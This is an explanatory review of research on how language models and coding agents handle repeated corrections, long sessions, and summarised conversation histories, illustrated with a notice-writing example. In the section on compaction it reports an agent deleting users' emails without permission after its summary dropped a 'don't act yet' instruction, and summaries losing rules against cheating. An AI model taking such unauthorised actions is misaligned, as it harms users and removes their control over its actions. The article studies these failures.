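FeatureLoop seems to contradict this, because its agents completed more tasks when they received requests in stages than when they had the full specification. The agents kept their conversation from stage to stage, so their earlier answers were also in the context.

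"How long before Jay's ready?" has no answer yet, so anything the model proposes is a guess that a later message may overturn. In FeatureLoop, by contrast, the first request describes something the agent can build and test. Feng and colleagues checked that every stage was feasible and that a program could meet the new requirements while keeping the old ones. A later request usually adds to the earlier work without making it wrong.

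A seventh task in the lost-in-conversation study supports this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time. They did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, presumably because each part could be translated separately.

The tasks also differ in size. A complete instruction in the lost-in-conversation study asks for one function or one calculation, and good models already score about 90 on many of those tasks, so working in stages has little room to improve the results. The FeatureLoop specifications are much larger, so the extra working sessions that came with the stages had more room to help. The agents could also run the program and see what it did, whereas a model in a plain chat has only the text of its earlier answers.

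One could test the first explanation by splitting the FeatureLoop requests at awkward points, so that the early messages leave out something the agent has to guess. If the advantage of stages disappeared, the main problem would be incomplete requests rather than the number of messages. Until someone does this, the safest approach is for the organiser to give the date, price, length, tone and audience together, because each affects the whole notice, while the line about parking can be added later.

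### Starting again from one request

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends starting a new conversation when one has gone wrong, and putting all the requirements in the first message. The preprint suggests asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into the new chat. It also mentions that users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, advise one another to open new chats often.

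The best evidence for this advice is the difference in results between the recap and the single message, which contain the same list. But the researchers didn't test the complete procedure. They had checked the pieces of their single message by hand, whereas a real user would rely on her memory or on the model's summary of a messy chat. The experiment with the mediator, which rewrites a conversation as one request, comes closer to testing it, but the mediator recovered only about 60% of the loss. Huang and colleagues describe a similar system, ERGO, which merges the user's earlier messages into one prompt and leaves out the model's answers. It did better than the full conversation on mathematics and code, but only in artificial conversations.

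Makers of coding tools have built some of this into their products. Huang and colleagues report that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use methods such as discarding old output from other programs, summarising early turns when space runs out, and letting users clear or condense the history themselves. Clearing a coding session also loses less than clearing a chat about a notice, because the files stay on the computer and the agent can read them again.

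A restart loses anything that was only in the old conversation. The organiser may forget to repeat in her new message a request she made in round three, such as leaving out the teacher's surname. If she has the model write a summary of the old conversation, it may list "suitable for beginners" as one of her requirements, although that was the model's own guess. She should read the summary as carefully as a draft and delete anything she didn't ask for.

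She also has to decide whether to bring the latest draft along. If she leaves it out, she loses any sentences she liked, and the model's new notice may go wrong somewhere else. But including it brings back the text that may have been causing the trouble. Pasting the draft into her own message probably won't make it harmless, because in Nam and colleagues' experiment a wrong answer from the user did about as much damage as one that seemed to come from the model. If only one or two sentences are worth keeping, she can paste just those. If most of the draft is right, it is probably better to correct the faulty words by hand than to start again.

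## Why corrections fade in long sessions

Suppose the organiser uses one chat all term to write the notice, emails to participants and a page for the library's website. In round three she asked the model to leave out the teacher's surname. It did so for weeks, then included the surname in an email.

There are three likely causes. Her request may still be in the context but have less effect because the context has grown long. It may conflict with an older instruction, if she first asked for the teacher's full name and then changed her mind. Or the software may have dropped the request when it shortened the conversation. (Old drafts that contain the surname could add to the problem, as the previous section described.) A reminder should help in all three cases, but only the third means the model can no longer read her request.

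### Length on its own

Measuring the effect of length requires keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. They put the facts at the start and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word to check that it could still find them.

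With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the input was padded only with blank spaces. Results for the larger models varied. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, Gemini gained 6, and Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge but only 6 on mathematics. Claude's large loss on one task looks more like a reaction to a very odd input than a general effect of length. Newer models have replaced all five models tested.

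Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When GPT-4o first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from that short copy, its results on another long-text test improved by up to 4%. The organiser could similarly ask the model to list her requirements before it revises.

Agents read a lot of text, and their results tend to get worse as it accumulates. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, dropped sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps the task the same while enlarging the agent's environment, and success rates generally fell there too. But a larger environment also gives the agent more to search through, so the length of the text may not be the only cause.

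*ProgramDistill* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Its harder tasks combine more repairs that depend on one another. From the easiest tasks to the hardest, the typical input grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. But most of the growth in length came in the easier half of the range, while scores kept falling through the hardest tasks. Harder tasks also had lower scores among runs of similar length. So the dependent repairs probably lowered scores more than the extra text did.

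*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly concludes that the number of steps matters more than context length, because performance got worse when the study limited how much context an agent could keep. But limiting context also removes information, which could hide any benefit from reading less.

Forty rounds of revision to a 150-word notice come to only about 10,000 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to make a recent model stop following the organiser's request about the surname.

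### Old instructions that compete with new ones

Suppose the price of the class was £12, then £14, and is now £15. All three prices are in the conversation, and the model has to use the last one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a long list of updates to 46 categories. "Visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to "tools" and "landform" in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of each category. The researchers varied the number of values per category, $n$, from 3 to 400. Accuracy $A$ fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $n$:

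$$A(n) \approx a - b\,\ln n$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. Each doubling of $n$ lowers accuracy by the same number of points, $b \ln 2$, so accuracy drops as much between 4 and 8 values as between 100 and 200. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. When a model was wrong, it usually gave an outdated value, although at very high counts it increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

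More updates also make the list longer, so Wang and Sun kept the list fixed and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46. The list's length can't explain that difference, but reporting 46 values is also a bigger task than reporting two.

Telling the models to forget earlier updates, with an instruction such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art", raised accuracy by less than ten points, and the wrong answers then clustered around where the instruction appeared. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the current values and the assistant answered, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

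Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they used. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the experiment with 39 models, some of them newer, and also asked for the first value of each category. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. With 300 values, average accuracy on the first value was still 25%. Every model recalled first values better than latest ones, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values perfectly but ranked 35th of 39 on the latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both. Unlike Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj found no clear link between a model's size and its accuracy on the latest value.

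The experiments show a real weakness, but it should rarely affect a notice, because few people change a price 300 times. With three values per category, most of these models were nearly always right, even when they had 46 categories to track.

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on five tasks from real software projects, a setting closer to ordinary use. For each task, the final requirements stayed the same, but the user either stated them once, repeated them, gave them in parts, replaced an old rule with the final one, or cancelled a temporary rule. The agent began work only after reading the whole history. The models, all from 2026, included GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.7 Code.

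Agents met all the requirements in 78.8% of runs when the user stated them once, 81.1% when the user replaced an old rule, and 80.3% when the user cancelled a temporary one. A single clear replacement therefore did not measurably reduce compliance on average.

Wu and colleagues give more emphasis to another result. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the plain statement, it failed with at least one of the four other versions. Chance may explain most of these failures. If an agent fails 10% of the time whatever the wording, the chance of at least one failure in four more runs is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. Running the plain version four more times would show how many of the 35 failures the history caused.

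### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's distance from its instructions stops growing as a conversation continues, contrary to the common view that it keeps increasing. In one of their tasks, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while later messages asked it to be more conversational or add personal anecdotes. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal in conversations with a shop or an airline.

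At each turn $t$, they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next piece of text, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, which served as the reference:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

$D_t$ is zero if the two models agree completely. To find out where it settles, the researchers fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

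If $b$ is negative, large distances tend to shrink and small ones to grow, so $D_t$ moves towards $D^*$. The distances stayed within a band instead of growing steadily. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The evidence is limited. The conversations in the bullet-point task had only eight turns, and the models (two versions of Llama 3.1, and Qwen2 7B) have long been superseded. A negative $b$ is weak evidence in such short series because a random walk often produces one too. A steady distance from GPT-4.1 also doesn't mean that the model is following its instructions.

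Still, compliance should level off if the model can recover after it stops following a correction. Suppose the model stops following the surname request in 5% of the rounds when it has been following it, and starts again in 20% of the rounds when it hasn't. In the long run, it will follow the request 80% of the time. The model can't recover this way once the request is no longer in the context.

### Requirements that disappear during a coding session

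In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how much of a design survives a long session. They turned each of 20 machine-learning papers into a series of about 60 coding requests. The requests started with a vague idea and gradually revealed the method, without showing the agent the paper. In the comparison condition, the agent got the whole paper at the start.

The papers contain 371 components. A judging model scored each component in the finished program from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). The researchers also measured the share of functions and classes from earlier modules that the final program used, since an agent may build a part correctly and then bypass it. The overall score, from 0 to 1, weights the two measures equally.

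| Agent | How it got the design | Component score | Share reused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | gradually | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Code | all at once | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Codex | gradually | 3.24 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Codex | all at once | 3.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Both agents reused about half as much of their earlier work when they received the design gradually. Only Claude Code also implemented the components less faithfully. By request 40 of 97 in one session, the user had decided that each step of a model must update three quantities, including a set of coordinates. The agent built a module that did this, but later bypassed it when assembling the complete program and left out the coordinate update. As in FeatureLoop, the agents' own tests did not reliably detect such losses.

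The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the requests stated only about two thirds of the components unambiguously and the agent had to infer most of the rest, whereas the paper specified all of them. The study also scored only the final program, so it doesn't show when a requirement was lost or which of the three causes was responsible. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

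Yan and colleagues then added ProjectGuard, a program that records settled design decisions and where each one is in the code. Before every request, it gives the agent a short brief based on this record. With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's component score rose to 3.00, which closed 90% of the gap, and the number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181. So a written record recovered most of what the long session had lost, even though the agent had read all the same requests without it.

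The MultiChallenge benchmark tests similar abilities in ordinary chats. It checks whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction, uses facts the user mentioned before, stays consistent with its own answers and reliably edits earlier versions of a text. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, March 2026) reports a top score of 65.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.1 at 63.41%. The update also revised 54 tasks and changed the judging model, so these scores aren't directly comparable with older ones.

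Models had become much better at keeping instructions. The hardest part was still editing earlier versions, which is closest to a correction loop. The best score there was 57.5%, and the average was about 38.5%. Newer models have replaced the leaders in that ranking too.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction replaces a conversation that nears the context limit with a summary, which the model itself usually writes. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses a typical prompt, asking the model to include key facts, decisions, tool results and whatever it needs to continue.

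Suppose the model suggested the heading "Clay for the Soul" and the organiser replied, "No, too flowery. Just call it 'Pottery class'." Twenty rounds later, the software summarises the chat:

> The user is writing a notice for a £15 pottery class on 12 March. The headings discussed were "Clay for the Soul" and "Pottery class". The next step is to add a line about parking.

Everything in this summary is true, but it includes "Clay for the Soul" without saying that the organiser rejected it, so the model may now choose that heading. The summary also leaves out her reason, so the next heading may be just as flowery. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that more will be lost if the software later summarises the summary, and suggests keeping the full history in a file that the model can search.

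Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied what happens to instructions about how to do a task when a session is compacted into a summary. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 that lost it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

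In a larger test, the researchers inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and summaries kept only 17% of them on average. This probably overstates the loss in a normal conversation. The histories consisted of about 128 unrelated conversations joined end to end, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant. Most of the summarising models were also fairly small. But when Wang and colleagues used real instructions from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

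Stronger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested agents on long research and programming tasks. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But in one set of tasks, the user had given three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth.

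The scores held up because the agent could reread its own files, while the rules existed only in the conversation. In real sessions from the SWE-chat data, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary is therefore more likely to drop an instruction like "Leave out the surname" than a description of the task.

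### Better ways to shorten the history

One option is to condense the conversation a little at a time. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to condense every four exchanges in the background. Worked examples show the model when to keep the user's exact words, combine messages or leave something out. Under a simple rule, the method skips this step if the user has written a lot and the answers keep returning to the same material.

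MT-OSC shortened the history by up to 72% in ten-round conversations. Accuracy changed little, and there is no firm evidence that it improved. When instructions came in pieces, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.8% for school mathematics and from 74.7% to 77.3% for Python code. But it also rose by 2.5 points for database queries, where the history had hardly changed, so gains of this size could be chance. Accuracy in recalling earlier content fell from 94.2% to 92.2%. Across all ten sets of tasks, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B, which has since been superseded.

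Wang and colleagues instead keep the user's standing instructions apart from the summary. A separate step collects them in a list, which the software adds after every compaction. More than 90% of the instructions then survived in all three of their controlled settings. The organiser can do the same by keeping an up-to-date list and pasting it in now and then.

The model can also learn to edit its own context. *Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes agents that do this while they work. The software divides the context into numbered blocks, such as the task or the output of one command. The model can write a short code to delete a block, replace it with a shorter version or add a note, and the software makes the change before the next turn. An agent might delete the block containing a file it no longer needs and reduce a long error log to one line.

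To produce the training examples, a stronger model, GLM 5.3, annotated almost 180,000 recorded agent sessions in two steps. First it read each complete session and marked when the agent no longer needed each block, and it had to cite a specific event for each mark. Then it went through the session again without seeing what came next and wrote the edits. Each edit took effect before the next step of the example, so the agents trained on contexts that earlier edits had changed.

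The researchers tested two fairly small models on four sets of programming and command-line tasks. For LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, average success rose from 48.3% with the original model and ordinary compaction to 53.9%, with 36% fewer tokens. For Qwen3.6 35B, it rose from 52.4% to 56.9% against the same baseline, with 15% fewer tokens. The extra training on agent sessions doesn't seem to explain the gain, because LongCat reached only 47.3% when it trained on the same sessions but had to make its edits by calling external tools.

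Nobody corrected the agents during these tasks, so the results don't show how such a model would treat a correction. Ideally, it would delete "Clay for the Soul" and keep a note that the organiser found it too flowery. But the model can edit everything except the block with the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so it could also delete the request about the surname if it treated that request as no longer needed.

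## Measuring convergence

To see whether a correction loop converges, an experimenter has to check every requirement after every round, and record whether the revision made the latest requested change and kept what was already right. Most experiments on models report a single figure, such as the share of tasks an agent completed, which isn't enough here because a model can act on every correction and still never meet all the requirements. The number of rounds also matters, since the person correcting the model would rather send two corrections than nine.

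### Two loops with four requirements

Suppose the notice needs (1) the date, (2) no more than 150 words, (3) the price and (4) a line saying what the £15 covers. After each draft, the organiser points out one requirement it misses. In loop A, the four drafts meet requirements {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} in turn. In loop B, five drafts alternate between {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, because the model removes the line about the £15 to meet the word limit, then exceeds the limit when it puts the line back.

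| Measure | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requirements met | 62.5% | 75% |
| Corrections acted on | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Requirements kept from one draft to the next | 6 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Drafts until all four are met | 4 | never |

Loop B has the higher average and fixes the latest complaint every time, but it never produces a finished notice. Its average is high only because its first draft already met three requirements. The problem shows up in retention. If $M_t$ is the set of requirements that draft $t$ meets, then:

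$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_t |M_t \cap M_{t+1}|}{\sum_t |M_t|}$$

Each of B's four revisions starts with three requirements met and keeps two of them, so B's retention is 8/12, or 67%. FeatureLoop used a stricter rule, counting a requirement as retained only if it worked at every later check. By that rule, B retains the date and the price but not the other two requirements, so its retention is 50%.

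Retention can also be high because a model did nothing, as when it returns the first draft unchanged. *LoopsBench* (2026) counts each time a coding agent breaks a requirement that used to pass. It interprets that count together with the share of tasks solved, because an agent that completes very little has few passing requirements to break.

Two papers use the term "incorporation rate" for different measures. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests agents that revise research reports, defines the rate for comments on content as the share of the requirements raised in the feedback that the new version fully meets. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) defines it as the share of all the requirements the previous draft missed that the new version meets. If a draft misses four requirements, the feedback raises one of them, and the model fixes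 only that one, the first rate is 100% and the second is 25%.

The second of these papers also shows that a net score can hide gains and losses that offset each other. In one comparison, reports met 51.6% of their criteria before revision and 51.9% after, although the revision met about 15% of the criteria previously missed and lost about 15% of those previously met. Comparing only the first and last versions can hide even more. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) includes one measure that subtracts the first turn's test results from the eighth's and another that checks every turn. Loop B would score zero on the subtraction because its first and last drafts meet the same requirements.

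### Success within a number of attempts

The usual score for repeated attempts is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, proposed a counterpart in which the model gets feedback after each failure and can revise. The two formulas differ only in what the model reads:

$$\text{Pass@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le t\le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\Big], \qquad Y_{i,t}\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

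$$\text{Seq@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le t\le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\Big], \qquad Y_{i,t}\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i, H_{i,t-1})$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the model's $t$-th attempt at task $x_i$. $V_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, so its maximum over the attempts at a task is 1 if any of them passes. In Seq@K, the model also reads $H_{i,t-1}$, the history of its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

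The researchers tested 16 models on 7 benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The benchmarks covered complex instructions, specialist knowledge, medical questions, research reports and short Python programs. These are the percentages of tasks solved within five attempts on HumanEval Pro, one of the Python sets:

| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
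|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |

Gemini ranked last with independent attempts but second when it saw the failed tests. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 to 6.7 points. Sonnet rose there from last of seven models to a four-way tie for first at 100%. With that many perfect scores and only 30 tasks, the test could hardly separate the models any more.

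The changed rankings matter to someone choosing a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a buyer who tries four models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, picks the best and then uses it with feedback on new tasks. Models picked by Pass@5 solved an average of 70.8% of the new tasks, compared with 96.8% for those picked by Seq@3, and the Seq@3 trial cost about a fifth less. The size of the 26-point difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 7 to 45), but the result clearly favours testing a model the way one intends to use it.

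### Gains from feedback and gains from resampling

Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68. Much of this correlation comes from the first attempt, which is nearly the same in both. When Yen and colleagues counted only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation fell to −0.08. They conclude that using feedback is a separate ability from succeeding by repeated sampling.

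The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and resampling produced no gain in 11 of the 26 combinations. The combinations also mix very different benchmarks. On the medical questions, models gained 50 to 77 points from feedback and at most about 3 from resampling. On AdvancedIF, they gained 13 to 30 points from resampling and had less room to gain from feedback because they started higher. The correlation therefore partly reflects differences between benchmarks rather than between models. The HumanEval Pro results, which it excludes, are better evidence because the models all did the same tasks and responded very differently to the same kind of feedback.

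As in the code-repair loops, some of the gain comes from information that the first request lacked. The feedback on AdvancedIF gave the grader's verdict on each requirement, and the coding feedback showed up to two failed tests, usually with the expected output. Yen and colleagues therefore say that a Seq@K figure is meaningless without a statement of what feedback the model received.

### When the gains come

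Two models can reach the same Seq@5 at different speeds. Yen and colleagues describe this with an early-gain share and a last-gain share:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Seq@2}-\text{Seq@1}}{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@1}}, \qquad \text{LGS} = \frac{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@4}}{\text{Seq@5}-\text{Seq@1}}$$

On DKR, a benchmark of specialist reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its gain on the first retry and none on the last. Claude Opus 4.7 made 33% of its gain on the first retry and 7% on the last, but solved almost twice as many tasks in the end. Someone sending only one correction would do slightly better with Gemini, but Opus is the better choice for someone willing to send four.

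These early-gain shares come from few tasks. Gemini's 86% is six of seven tasks, and Opus's 7% is a single task. The shares also depend on the feedback. Qwen3.6 Max's share was 20% in one setup and 50% and 57% in two others. The same caution applies to the Debugging Decay Index, which summarises the timing of gains with one fitted curve.

### What revisions did with the feedback

To see why attempts failed, Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It classified 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 44% as addressing all. A second model assigned the same category to 80% of the revisions it checked. No people labelled this set, so the percentages are approximate.

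Some failures were obvious. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program. Other failures looked like real revisions. In one task, the model played an adviser on side jobs and had to decline unrelated questions. GPT-5.2 answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After feedback that it should have declined, it kept answering and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

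Even revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed, because they broke a requirement that had passed before. GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast against 18 numbered requirements, and its five attempts failed these:

$$\{4,8,11,16\} \to \{8,11,16\} \to \{4,16\} \to \{4\} \to \{11\}$$

The number of failures fell from four to one, but the run did not converge steadily. Requirement 4 was fixed, broken and fixed again, and requirement 11 failed in the last attempt after passing in the two before it. This run scores zero on Seq@5, the same as a run that never improved.

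### A critic who has the list

Yen and colleagues also measured criterion repair, the share of initially missed requirements that the best later attempt meets. They pooled results from five models on 30 DKR tasks each. The models repaired 36.5% of the missed requirements with independent attempts, 34.4% when told only that they had failed, and 36.8% when given comments from a critic model that didn't have the grading list. When the critic had the list, they repaired 73.8%.

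For two of the five models, the critic with the list gave direct instructions while the critic without it asked questions, so the style of feedback also differed. For the other three, both critics asked questions, and the gap was still 28 to 42 points. A fluent comment therefore helped little unless the critic knew what the grader would check. The organiser is better placed because the requirements are hers, although she may not have them all in mind.

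Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary also lowered success on some tasks, by 14.4 points on the medical questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on DKR. It made little difference on AdvancedIF or in coding, where the changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.8 points. This may be because a model can easily write a short function again, whereas a summary of a long report leaves out wording that the grader had accepted.

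### Other scores for repeated revision

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. It reports both the share of items met and the share of answers that meet every item. Over five turns without feedback, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that met every item rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. It reached 94.7% when the researchers gave the model the items it had missed, and 75.8% when they showed it the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the requirements, which a user could have included in the first message.

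*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Refine@K, which resembles Seq@K but shows the model only its latest program and the feedback on it. The tasks are 118 problems from university programming contests. As in a real contest, the feedback on hidden tests gives only the type of error, such as a wrong answer or a program that ran too long. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B, which reason before answering, did better by refining than by starting over, while two models built on the same bases but without that reasoning did worse.

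*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang et al., 2025) measures speed separately from eventual success. A program that first passes at attempt $k$ scores $1/k$ for speed, and recall is the share of problems the model solves within ten turns of feedback. When the models saw all the test results but no comments, GPT-4o had the higher speed score (57.9 against GPT-4's 56.1), but GPT-4 solved more problems (70.5% against 67.6%). The speed score mostly reflects first drafts, since success at the first attempt counts 1 and success at the fourth only 0.25. FeatureLoop's score also penalises extra corrections, but an unfinished program scores zero.

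Han and colleagues made a cheaper version of their test from recorded conversations, and it ranked the models in much the same order. But in this version the tested model revises another model's draft at every turn, so any damage it does is not carried over to the next turn. The recorded version therefore can't measure retention.

### After the first success

Seq@K stops at the first attempt that passes, and Refine@K and ConvCodeWorld also score only whether or when a model first succeeds. These scores suit a user who also stops at the first success, but like the exact-length experiment, they don't measure any later damage to finished work.

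Suppose two models each get half of their first drafts right and fix half of the wrong drafts in each round. The first model never breaks a correct draft, while the second breaks 30% of them per round. Both have a Seq@5 of 97%. If the organiser keeps asking for changes, the first model's share of correct notices approaches 100%, while the second's approaches 62.5%, according to the limit formula.

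Picking the best attempt afterwards has a similar effect. In the DKR comparison, the best later attempt missed only about 2% of the requirements met at first. The podcast review shows how much can break in the attempts this measure leaves out.

RefineBench includes a case in which revision did damage that was visible only at the level of single checklist items. Lee and colleagues tracked DeepSeek R1 as it revised its answers without feedback. The model lost about 6% of what had been right between the first and second turns. It lost 43% between the second and third, and the share that was right fell from 44% to 33%. These percentages must refer to checklist items, because fewer than 9% of the model's answers met a whole checklist at any turn. That share barely moved, from 8.1% at the first turn to 7.9% at the last.

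An experimenter could measure lasting convergence by continuing to request changes once a notice is correct. The simulated organiser might ask for a line about parking, then for a different heading, and a program would check the date, price and length each time. The result would be the share of these notices that are still correct after five more requests.

### Small edits and right answers

It is tempting to measure convergence by how much the text changes, since a program can compare two drafts without knowing the requirements. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, explain what shrinking edits can establish. Let $x^*$ be the text the loop is heading for, and $D_t$ the average distance between it and the draft after round $t$. If each round multiplies this distance by at most $\rho < 1$ and randomness adds at most $\sigma$ on average, then:

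$$D_t \le \frac{\sigma}{1-\rho} + \rho^t\left(D_0 - \frac{\sigma}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The second term approaches zero, and the draft ends up within about $\sigma/(1-\rho)$ of $x^*$. The paper applies this to the experiment in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts. The fitted curve implies $\rho \approx 0.40$ and $\sigma \approx 0.002$. Once the edits are as small as the random variation, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to change much.

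The inequality does not imply that $x^*$ is a good text, and many of the failed exact-length loops settled on a wrong one. Shrinking edits also don't show that the loop would reach the same text from a different first draft. Wu, Yu and Yin suggest testing this by revising several different first drafts and measuring whether they become more similar.

Small edits can also hide an oscillation. In loop B, each revision adds or removes one line of perhaps ten words in a notice of about 150, so about 93% of the text stays the same. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds earlier would reveal the cycle. Large edits aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a request for a plainer tone may require changing every sentence.

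### Simulated users

Many of these experiments replace the person with a user simulator, which can make a loop look easier than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent, then had 31 simulators carry out the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of messages from the GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% of people's.

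The people were playing a role, and customer service differs from editing a notice, but coding shows a similar pattern. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) quotes a real user who wrote "yea dude its just like not updating". The model simulating that user in a replay of the session instead told the agent which function calls to fix. That simulator put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. An agent that needs such help would appear to converge quickly in simulation but stall with a person who can only describe what is on the screen.

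*TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with the recorded behaviour of five AI researchers. The simulator was good at deciding when to object, and stayed silent in 94% of the cases where the researcher had stayed silent, but it was worse at recovering the exact preference behind a correction. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), when both a simulator and the real developer sent a substantive follow-up, about 60% of the simulator's messages contained everything the developer had asked for, 30% contained part of it and 10% had nothing in common with it.

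The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a smaller spread, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and its simulator gave only 4 wrong replies out of 312. But a real user sometimes forgets a word limit or changes her mind, and a simulator that never does so can't test how a model copes.

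Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way.

### Model graders

Tone has no simple test, so experimenters often have a model decide whether a response meets each requirement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checked whether these graders respond to the requirement at all. The researchers kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the requirement, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed requirements, so some may have been unclear, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

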